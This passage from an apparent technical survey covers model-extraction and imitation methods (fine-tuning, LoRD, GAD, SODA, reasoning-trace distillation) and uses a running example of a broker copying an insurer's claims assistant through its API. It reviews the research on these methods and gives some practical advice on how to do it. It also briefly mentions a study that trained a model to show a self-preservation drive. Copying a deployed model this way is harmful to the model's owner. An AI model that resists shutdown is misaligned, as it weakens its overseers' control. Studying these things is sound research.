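On PIQA, LoRD closed 79% of the gap between the untouched model and the target, and fine-tuning closed 67%. LoRD's 2.3-point lead in Finnish is only slightly larger than the variation among the fine-tuned copies, about 2 points from run to run. Fine-tuning did slightly better on the last two tasks. On every task except summaries, as few as 16 answers from the target produced most of the improvement.

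Liang and colleagues also trained copies on GPT-3.5-turbo's token probabilities. These copies scored 75.9% on PIQA, no better than copies fine-tuned on text. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they scored 46.3%, compared with 40.8% for LoRD and 41.4% for the target. Token probabilities carry more information than text in principle, but with 64 queries they had no consistent advantage.

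### Does LoRD need fewer queries?

Liang and colleagues report that LoRD needs about 87% fewer queries than fine-tuning. That figure comes from a single chart comparing the number of queries at which each method stopped improving on PIQA. That point is hard to locate when results vary by a couple of percentage points between runs. Liu and colleagues included LoRD in their benchmark, but they tested four other methods when they varied the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries, so that experiment doesn't show whether LoRD needs fewer queries.

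The theoretical argument that LoRD needs fewer queries is weak. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, prompts of length $N_Q$ and answers of length $N_R$, Liang and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning needs on the order of $V^{N_Q} \cdot V^{N_R}$ queries to cover all possible text, while LoRD needs $V^{N_Q} \cdot C$ for some constant $C$, because the copy generates candidate answers itself. Both numbers are astronomically large for any realistic prompt, yet both methods produced useful copies from 16 queries, so neither formula describes how a pretrained model learns from examples. The copy's candidates also contain no new information about the target, so they can help the copy generalize from the stored answers but can't reveal a rule that no stored answer shows.

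On test prompts, the LoRD copy's token probabilities were sharper, meaning more concentrated on one choice, than the fine-tuned copy's. Their entropies were 0.122 and 0.275, and lower entropy means sharper probabilities. This is the reverse of the same paper's claim that fine-tuning makes the probabilities too sharp and LoRD avoids this. The KL divergence from the target was almost the same for both (0.033 for LoRD and 0.032 for fine-tuning). LoRD preserved the target's ranking of candidate tokens better, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.27, but the untouched model's correlation was already 0.68.

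Even if the 87% is right, cutting 500 queries to 65 saves only $1.65 at the 0.38 cents per query in the broker's earlier example. The saving would matter more if the insurer charged $1 per letter. LoRD also depends on the copy's ability to write reasonable candidates, and Liang and colleagues found that it sometimes did worse than fine-tuning when the copy had fewer than a billion parameters. A copy of the insurer's assistant built on the same base model would probably write good candidates from the start.

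### When the target scores the copy's text

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias directly. The copy writes a letter, the target says how probable it finds each token, and an update moves the copy toward what the target finds likely. A common objective is the reverse KL divergence. With $q$ for the target's distribution and $p$ for the copy's, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

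Reverse KL averages over the copy's answers, whereas the fine-tuning loss averages over the target's, so the copy gets feedback on the sentences it writes, including the bad ones. Reverse KL heavily penalizes answers that the target would almost never give, but it puts less pressure on the copy to cover everything the target might say. A small copy may therefore learn only one of the target's ways of answering.

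The imitator can compute $p$ but not $q$, because $q$ requires the target's probability for text the target didn't generate, which most APIs don't provide. Even if the API let the broker supply the beginning of a letter, estimating $q$ by sampling would be impractical, since 96 samples at each of 700 positions would take 67,200 calls per letter. A direct comparison also requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way, which they normally do when they share a base. The same-base mathematics experiments described earlier used on-policy distillation, but the researchers had full access to the target.

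An imitator could instead prompt the target to choose between two answers. Liang and colleagues tried this for German-to-English translation. With 16 queries, the best copy reached a BLEU-4 of 22.8, compared with 27.1 for LoRD in the same test. With 256 queries, the copies scored 5.0 or less, well below the 13.0 the model scored before this training. The target picks a winner even when both translations are bad, so the copy had no example of a good one. The target's choices were also unreliable. It picked the first translation in only 84 of 255 usable replies, although the order was random.

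### A discriminator in place of probabilities

Chi and colleagues replaced the missing probabilities with a second model trained to distinguish the target's answers from the copy's. They called the method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD).

1. The imitator fine-tunes the copy on the target's answers for one pass through the data. Over the same pass, it trains the discriminator, which starts from the copy's weights and has an extra output that gives each answer a score $D(x,y)$.
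2. The copy writes several answers to each prompt.
3. The discriminator scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO makes answers with above-average scores more likely.
4. The discriminator trains on pairs consisting of one answer from the target and one from the copy, $y_C$, with the loss $-\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_T) - D(x,y_C)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This pushes the target's score above the copy's.
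5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, so that the discriminator keeps up with the copy.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what the discriminator learns. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best possible score is

$$D^*(x,y) = \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the assistant approves a claim 90% of the time and the copy approves it half the time, "approve" should score higher than "refer" by $\log(0.9/0.5) - \log(0.1/0.5) = \log 9 \approx 2.2$. The log-ratio is the same one that appears in the reverse KL divergence, with its sign flipped. For a fixed discriminator at this optimum, an ordinary policy-gradient step to raise the copy's average score is therefore also a step to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The discriminator estimates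 from text alone what on-policy distillation would read off the target's probabilities.

Real discriminators fall well short of this ideal. They give one score for a whole letter, so the score doesn't show which sentence was wrong. They can also learn shallow cues such as length. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator after training it, the copy began to exploit it within about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A rule that affects 3% of claims may still contribute little to the score if formatting is an easier way to tell the models apart.

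Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, while the copy still learned only from its new answers. The copy changes after every update, so a discriminator trained only on the latest answers may stop detecting mistakes that the copy could make again.

### A cheaper alternative

Chen and colleagues dropped the discriminator. Their method, SODA, has the untouched starting model answer every prompt once and pairs each of its answers, $y_0$, with the target's. After a short warm-up of ordinary fine-tuning, the copy trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is

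$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_T \mid x)}{p_w(y_T \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_0 \mid x)}{p_w(y_0 \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_w$ is the copy after warm-up, and $\beta$ controls how far the copy may move from it. The loss falls as the copy assigns more probability to the target's answer and less to its own old answer. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way took about 4 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about 40 hours for GAD.

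The table shows cross-base results on 500 held-out chat prompts, with GPT-5-Chat as the target. GPT-4o scored the answers against its own, with 50 meaning equal quality. The target scored 51.7. Chen and colleagues took every figure except SODA's from Chi and colleagues and didn't rerun GAD.

| Copy's starting model | Untouched | Fine-tuning | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
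| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

These scores measure quality, so a better-scoring copy doesn't necessarily resemble the target more closely. The differences are also small, and Chi and colleagues picked the version of each copy with the best GPT-4o score. When Ma and colleagues retrained two of the starting models and used three other judges, GAD's average lead over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. Adding earlier comparisons raised the averages by another 1.0 to 2.0 points. The ranking is fairly consistent, but the gains are modest for the extra computation.

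When Chen and colleagues used another model family's answers as the bad examples, instead of the copy's own old answers, scores fell by about one point. Scores fell further with deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the copy's old answers with its newer ones partway through training also lowered scores, which they attribute to the newer answers no longer being clearly worse than the target's.

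That explanation suggests a problem for the broker. SODA relies on the target's answer being better than the starting model's, which is usually true when the target is GPT-5-Chat and the starting model is small. But the insurer's assistant and its public base may answer a cooking question equally well, and a pair of equally good answers adds only noise.

SODA can also exaggerate a preference. For example, suppose the assistant approves a claim 90% of the time and the base approves it half the time. When the two answers in a pair differ, the assistant's answer is "approve" nine times out of ten. If the warm-up leaves the copy at 50%, the DPO loss is lowest when the copy's odds of approving are $9^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$ this gives the correct 90%, but with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the copy would almost never refer the claim. Training normally stops long before that point,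 but ordinary fine-tuning is safer for an imitator who wants to know how often the assistant gives each answer to the same claim, because it aims at the target's own probabilities.

### Which method fits which access

On-policy distillation requires an API that gives the target's probabilities for text the imitator supplies, not just for the target's own answers.

| What the API returns | Suitable training | Calls to the target during training |
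|---|---|---|
| A label | Ordinary training on the labels | None |
| Text, with or without reasoning | Fine-tuning, then perhaps SODA, GAD or LoRD | None |
| Probabilities for its own answers | Fine-tuning on soft labels | None |
| Probabilities for text the imitator supplies | On-policy distillation | One for each answer scored |

Other text-only methods rely more on the target. Ma and colleagues mention OVD, in which the target scores answers in words, and ROPD, which judges answers by written criteria for each prompt.

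The broker gets only text, so fine-tuning is the first method to try. It is the cheapest option, and GAD and SODA both begin with it. If the copy handles claims well but sometimes goes wrong partway through long letters, the broker can try one of the other methods on the same stored answers. If it gets shop claims wrong because its training data contains none, more queries will help where a different loss would not.

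### Whether a LoRA adapter limits the copy

The broker could train all 8 billion weights or only an adapter. In the same-base case, an adapter can be enough in principle. If the insurer's own adapter has rank 8, a rank-8 adapter on the same matrices can hold exactly the same change $\Delta$. With a smaller rank $r$, the closest that the product $BA$ can come to $\Delta$ in one matrix is

$$\min_{B,A} \|\Delta - BA\|_F^2 = \sum_{i > r} s_i^2,$$

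where the left side adds up the squared errors of all the entries and $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of $\Delta$, which measure the strength of its independent components. If $\Delta$ has eight equally strong components, a rank-4 adapter misses half of its squared size. If two components dominate, it misses very little. Errors in the weights also don't translate directly into wrong answers.

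An owner who fine-tuned every weight may have made a change of much higher rank, but in the Amazon Nova experiments described earlier, low-rank approximations of such changes lost almost nothing. The adapter in a cross-base copy, however, has to make up for the difference between two pretrained models, and nothing suggests that this difference has low rank.

An adapter that could hold the right change may still not learn it from the available answers. Testing this requires training the same copy on the same data, once with an adapter and once with full training. Jiang trained every copy with a rank-16 adapter, so those results show that an adapter can learn a good deal across bases, but not what full training would have added. The broker can run a check with little compute by training at ranks 8, 16 and 64 on the same letters. If agreement with the assistant on held-out claims stops rising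 after rank 16, a larger adapter is unlikely to help, and the broker should try changing the prompts or the training method instead.

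## Why imitation can copy style without capability

Even with good prompts and a suitable training method, a copy can end up with its target's writing style but much less of its knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). By 2023, several groups had trained public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported near parity with it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues checked such claims by training their own copies. People liked the copies' answers, but on tests with known correct answers the copies did no better than the models they started from.

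### The ChatGPT copies

The target and the copies in this experiment had different base models. ChatGPT, the target, ran on a private OpenAI model, while the copies started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion. Gudibande and colleagues tried both broad imitation, which aims to reproduce all of a target's behavior, and local imitation, which aims to reproduce it on one task.

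Broad imitation required no new prompts to ChatGPT, because its users had already posted many answers online. The training data combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. Across all the experiments, the training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Each copy trained on its data once, with the ordinary fine-tuning loss applied only to ChatGPT's words.

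About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. Gudibande and colleagues also ran four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia), HumanEval (short programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

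The crowd workers judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the copies trained on broad data scored no higher on the benchmarks than LLaMA without fine-tuning, and lower on some. As the training set grew, ratings leveled off early and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Using a larger base model raised both.

The first version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) used three of the four benchmarks and called imitation "a false promise" outright. The conference version added GSM8K and a test of summaries. Its conclusion is milder and describes imitation as useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic language.

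### Why the raters missed it

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the 13-billion-parameter copies matched ChatGPT's style. To set an upper limit for this match, they asked ChatGPT the same questions twice and compared its answers.

| Measure | Untouched LLaMA | Copy, 20 million tokens | Copy, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
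| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

With the full training set, the copy used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. The first 20 million tokens produced most of the change on every measure.

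The paper prints in full one pair of answers, from ChatGPT and the model trained to imitate it, to a question about how two reinforcement-learning methods differ. Both answers start with an overview, list differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the imitation model's is wrong throughout, though only a reader who knows the subject would notice.

Few raters could have known every subject, and checking takes time. The scoring also counted ties in the copy's favor. Suppose the insurer's assistant is right and the broker's copy is wrong on 40 of 100 claims. If raters notice one in four of these mistakes and otherwise call the two letters equal, they will rate 90% of the copy's letters as equal or better. Gudibande and colleagues had also sensibly removed coding and non-English prompts from the test, because crowd workers can't review them reliably, but this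 excluded some of the prompts on which a weak copy would have failed most visibly.

Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem. Its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', although it preferred ChatGPT's own answers slightly more often than they did.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) report a more extreme case in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, though their experiment had no target model to copy. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B, one on 1,000 examples of good general chat answers and the other on 1,000 worked mathematics problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the chat-trained model got 14.7% right and the mathematics-trained model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the chat-trained model's on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics-trained model's on 0.24%.

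The mathematics-trained model alone was right on at least $46.5 - 14.7 = 31.8\%$ of the problems. The judge preferred that model on at most 0.24% of them, so on more than 31% of all the problems it either chose a wrong answer over a right one or called them equal. The judge did better on questions that require combining two facts, where it preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

### Training on one task at a time

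Local imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues took ten trivia questions from the validation set of Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 more, with answers of a few words. For a second task, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages. The table compares copies trained on these targeted sets with copies trained on the broad collection. The shares of the gap closed are calculated from the paper's scores.

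| Starting model | Training data | Factual questions | Gap closed | News summaries (ROUGE-1) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | – | 22.1 | – |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | – | 27.3 | – |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
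| ChatGPT | – | 31 | – | 39.9 | – |

Training on 6,000 short examples improved performance on factual questions, while training on the whole broad collection made it worse. The case for targeting is weaker for summaries. The smaller copy's summaries improved nearly as much from general conversations as from 200,000 targeted examples, perhaps because ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so a suitable length and format raise the score.

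The examples probably improved LLaMA's score on factual questions by teaching it to give a short answer instead of a paragraph. It probably had many of the facts already, since a set of 6,000 trivia questions can't contain the answers to most others that someone might ask. Broad training could have lowered the score by making replies chattier, because the test counts only exact matches. Gudibande and colleagues suggest something similar when they blame the tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. If so, the broad copies lost less knowledge than their scores imply.

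The insurer's assistant does one job, so the broker is attempting local imitation. That alone makes the pessimistic half of the 2023 result a poor guide to how well the broker's copy will work.

### The argument about base models

Gudibande and colleagues explain their results with an argument that has four steps.

1. Knowledge and skill come mainly from pretraining. A modest amount of fine-tuning changes how a model answers and helps it use what it knows, but adds little to that knowledge.
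2. The model underneath ChatGPT learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA did.
3. A copy built on LLaMA therefore keeps most of LLaMA's limits, unless the imitator collects varied data on a scale much closer to that of pretraining.
4. An imitator should therefore look for a better base before looking for more answers.

The flat benchmark scores support the first step for general chat data, and the results on factual questions are consistent with it if the explanation above is right. The second step is an assumption. Nobody outside OpenAI could test ChatGPT's base model, so the experiment can't show how much of ChatGPT's lead came from pretraining and how much from OpenAI's fine-tuning, which was also private. The fourth step uses model size as a proxy for quality, as the paper acknowledges. Larger models also score higher before any imitation (20 against 17 on the factual questions), so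 part of any rise in scores with size reflects that initial advantage, whether or not larger models imitate better.

The paper names other weaknesses. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would inflate the gap. The copies were trained only by fine-tuning on stored answers, without newer methods that also use the copy's own attempts.

The paper also claims that imitating a more knowledgeable model can teach a copy to make things up. Suppose the assistant's letters often name an approved repair firm, but the list of firms was not in the training data of the broker's base model. For a town that appears in no stored letter, the copy can't work out which firm is right. But those letters always name a firm and never say that the right one is unknown. Training therefore lowers the loss by spreading the copy's probability over plausible names, and in use the copy will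 pick one and state it with complete confidence. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect, in which the quality of models' answers declined when they copied the response patterns of datasets from knowledgeable sources.

### When the copy has the same base

The argument depends on a gap between two base models, and the broker can avoid that gap by downloading the insurer's base. Let $S_T$ and $S_C$ be the scores of the target and the copy on some test, and $S_{B_T}$ and $S_{B_C}$ the scores of their untouched bases. Then

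$$S_T - S_C = \underbrace{(S_T - S_{B_T})}_{\text{added by the owner's fine-tuning}} + \underbrace{(S_{B_T} - S_{B_C})}_{\text{gap between the bases}} - \underbrace{(S_C - S_{B_C})}_{\text{gained by the copy}}.$$

In the earlier example, the base got 40 difficult claims right, the target 70 and the copy 64, so the remaining gap is $30 + 0 - 24 = 6$ points. If the broker had used a different base that scored 25 and the copy had still gained 24 points, the gap would be $30 + 15 - 24 = 21$ points. For ChatGPT, only the sum of the first two terms is known. On the factual questions, that sum was 11 points for the larger LLaMA.

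When the two models share a base, the middle term is zero, so the 2023 explanation for why copies fall short doesn't apply. Only what the fine-tuning added remains to be copied. This is an inference, because Gudibande and colleagues tested no same-base pair, but their paper partly supports it. They expect companies that fine-tune off-the-shelf models on private data to be "comparatively more vulnerable to imitation". They also write that a group with an equally good base could easily mimic another model's persona and behavior, though they don't say the same of its knowledge or skills.

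The first term can also be large. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapted SmolLM3, a public model with 3 billion parameters, to school mathematics. They reached at most 58.4% starting from the pretrained version, but 82.8% starting from the version its makers had already fine-tuned extensively. That fine-tuning had included the benchmark's training problems, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an imitator who starts from the pretrained version of such a model has to copy much more than style.

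An experiment could refute the inference. Researchers could take two base models that do equally well on insurance claims, fine-tune one on private claim files to make a target, and train a copy from each base on the same letters written by the target. They would then score the copies only on their decisions. The inference would be wrong if the same-base copy picked up the letters' style but stayed about as accurate as the untouched base, even with plenty of letters covering every type of claim in the test. The target's own training would already have shown that this base can learn the task, so the failure would have to come from the letters or from how the copy learned from them. If the two copies did equally well, that would show that a good base matters but the target's own base has no special value.

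The BERT classifiers described earlier come closest to this test. Krishna and colleagues' same-base copy nearly matched its target on film reviews, and it only had to pick a label, so style can't explain the score. But the task was narrow, and cross-base copies did well on other tasks in the same study. The results are therefore better evidence that local imitation works than that sharing a base helps.

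### Whether fine-tuning teaches only style

How much the owner's fine-tuning adds is part of an older dispute. The 1,000 chat examples that fooled GPT-4o came from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, who had proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and the later training that turns it into an assistant mainly teaches it which format to use with people. ("Alignment" here means that later training.)

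If fine-tuning teaches only format, as the hypothesis claims, a copy built on a weaker base can learn the target's format but not its capabilities, which is what happened with imitations of ChatGPT. A copy built on the target's own base would already have those capabilities and would need to learn only the format.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without trying to imitate another model. Most of the examples came from web forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58%. The model also did better than one of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it consists of preferences between answers, the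 same kind of measure that made the ChatGPT copies look better than they were.

Other studies also support the hypothesis. Lin and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that they found most of the changes in stylistic words such as transitions, while the factual content came from the untuned model. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports on base models given a few example answers and rough hints about content, without fine-tuning. Their responses were as similar to the fine-tuned models' responses as those were to one another. The hints supplied part of the content, so this result doesn't show that the base models would have chosen that content without them. Ghosh and colleagues found that training with LoRA adapters taught models little more than how to begin a response and which stylistic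 words to use, and that training all the weights made the models' knowledge worse.

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

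$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{0.2} \approx 1.6$, taking it from 30% to about 48%. (The law has to break down before accuracy reaches 100%.)

They then sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. The models therefore needed far fewer examples to learn the format than to improve their accuracy, which matches the order in which the ChatGPT copies learned. The training data consisted mostly of the benchmarks' own training sets, so it suited the test far better than ShareGPT conversations suited MMLU.

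Fine-tuning also added facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on one question about each of 100 news events that happened after its original training data ended. The number of these questions it answered correctly rose from 8 to 65. That is mostly memorization, so they also tested it on questions whose answers followed from the events, such as who the father is of the singer with the year's most streamed song. Its score on these rose from 12 to 37. The score of a model that had first been trained on multi-step questions rose from 27 to 55. With only 100 events, the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases are too large to be chance.

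Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the two sides are partly arguing about an undefined word. They replace "superficial" with a length. Let $\theta$ be a pretrained model's weights and $T$ a task. Their measure is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on the task when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or an adapter. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every measured length is an upper limit.

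The tested pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. SmolLM3's accuracy on the same task, however, kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. On this account, Raghavendra and colleagues are right that the last points of accuracy can require a lot of information, but the hypothesis still holds for the first points.

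The measure also applies to the broker's stored letters, since a program can consist of training data. A model that gives a text probability $p$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the letters' length as a program is essentially their training loss in different units. If 1,000 claims and their letters total a million tokens, they would take up about 125 kilobytes at one bit per token. Whether this data is enough to reproduce the assistant depends on which claims it includes, but programs of that size have changed other models substantially.

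One objection to the hypothesis fails under the new definition. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can learn by changing its final layer, and finds that mathematical reasoning needs more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 and found that changing the final layer gave a longer program and a lower score than other methods. The procedure's failure therefore reflects the limits of the method more than how much the model had to learn.

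### Newer bases and more data

The warning about judges has held up best. It applies to the GAD and SODA results, where the copies and even some of the starting models, before any imitation training, scored within a few points of GPT-5-Chat. Those scores are not evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model has GPT-5-Chat's knowledge.

General imitation data has also harmed a much newer base model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-4B to show either concern for animal welfare or a drive for self-preservation. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of the training answers, and then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B itself rewrote them. The answers rewritten by GPT-4.1, a cross-base case, produced the stronger trait but lowered accuracy more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Using a stronger model than GPT-4.1 for the rewriting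 didn't remove the effect, which seemed to depend on how close the text was to the copy's own way of writing. Outputs from a lightly fine-tuned target on the same base should therefore do less damage, though the experiment didn't include such a target.

The claim that more data helps little holds for general conversations but not for examples that match the task, as was already clear in 2023. Raghavendra's *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, adds that a small number of examples teaches a model to reason in steps, while further examples bring smaller gains at a high cost. The gain also depends on the task. Among the cross-base copies described earlier, Llama3-8B improved a lot on everyday physics with 64 answers from its target, while Qwen3.5-4B improved little in medicine with 500. Worked solutions to mathematics problems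 seem to be a clear exception to the 2023 conclusion, since a few thousand of them can sharply raise a strong base model's scores.

Using a better base model is still good advice. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the model that was better at a task before fine-tuning stayed better after it, whatever the number of examples. But the 2023 copies failed because of the capability gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT in particular. Public base models have improved a great deal since then, and the gap now depends on which base and target an imitator picks.

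*Magpie* comes closest to repeating the ChatGPT experiment with a shared base. It used Llama-3's instruction-tuned models as targets. Meta had fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter one on more than 10 million examples and then on preferences between answers. Copies that started from the public 8-billion-parameter base and were only fine-tuned on Magpie's data performed about as well as Meta's version on three tests of chat quality, and beat it on one of them, AlpacaEval 2. However, only one of Magpie's two datasets came from the 8-billion-parameter target. The other came from the 70-billion-parameter model, which has a different base, so the result is only partly a same-base one. In all three tests, a language model judged the answers. The results show that the style produced by extensive fine-tuning can be copied with much less training, but not how much of the target's skill was copied with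 it.

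## How a few thousand reasoning traces transfer reasoning behavior

The 2023 copies of ChatGPT picked up its style but little of its accuracy. Training on a model's step-by-step solutions improves accuracy much more. In early 2025, several groups trained the same public model on between 817 and 17,000 such solutions. Its score on a difficult high-school mathematics exam roughly doubled in some experiments and more than tripled in others.

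### What a trace adds to an answer

In an invented example, a model is asked how much water escapes from a hose that leaks 3 liters every 4 minutes from 9:50 to 11:10. The answer is 60 liters, and a reasoning trace that reaches it might look like this.

| Text of the trace | What it does |
|---|---|
| I need the length of the leak in minutes, then the number of 4-minute periods. | Splits the problem into parts |
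| It lasts 1.2 hours, which is 72 minutes. 72 ÷ 4 = 18, and 18 × 3 = 54. | Calculates, with a mistake |
| Wait. 9:50 to 10:50 is 60 minutes, and 10:50 to 11:10 is 20 more. That makes 80. | Checks an earlier step |
| So 72 was wrong. 80 ÷ 4 = 20, and 20 × 3 = 60. | Goes back and repairs the answer |

A textbook solution would include only the plan and the correct calculation, so training on such solutions gives the base model no examples of noticing a mistake. Training on final answers alone also leaves out the method.

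A trace also contains far more text to learn from. With $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the final answer, the usual training loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(r, a \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \log p(a \mid x, r).$$

Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, so each answer carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, and a thousand answers hold about 1.2 kilobytes. In the first experiment below, a thousand examples with traces totaled 4.7 million tokens, or about 590 kilobytes at the one bit per token assumed earlier for the insurer's letters.

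Training on long traces also teaches the copy to write more before answering. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so the copy computes more per answer, and its later steps can use the results of earlier ones. An imitator gets none of this if the owner hides or rewrites the traces, a defense that a later section covers.

### Four experiments from early 2025

All four experiments started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a public model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. It had already learned to follow instructions, but it did not write long traces.

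For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) sent 59,029 questions, most of them in mathematics, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and stored its traces and answers. They removed failed calls, badly formatted examples and every question that either the 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could already solve. They then chose 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Training on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. A week after releasing the resulting model, they replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, and called the new version s1.1.

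*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used only 817 examples, with solutions from both people and models. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* used about 17,000 examples, nearly all from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Qwen reasoning model, and cost less than $450 to train. The academic follow-up to Sky-T1, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), trained some copies on QwQ's traces and others on a public set of 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1.

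| Experiment | Source of the traces | Examples | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH500, before and after | Bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 92.6% | Cross-base |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 26.7% → 56.7% | 84.0% → 94.4% | Cross-base |
| Ye and colleagues | People and several models | 817 | 16.5% → 57.1% | 79.4% → 94.8% | Mixed |
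| NovaSky | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 16.7% → 43.3% | 76.2% → 82.4% | Same-base |
| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 16.7% → 33.3% | 84.8% → 87.8% | Same-base |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 16.7% → 56.7% | 84.8% → 90.8% | Cross-base |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems. Newer models have exceeded these scores, which are useful here only for comparing a model before and after training.

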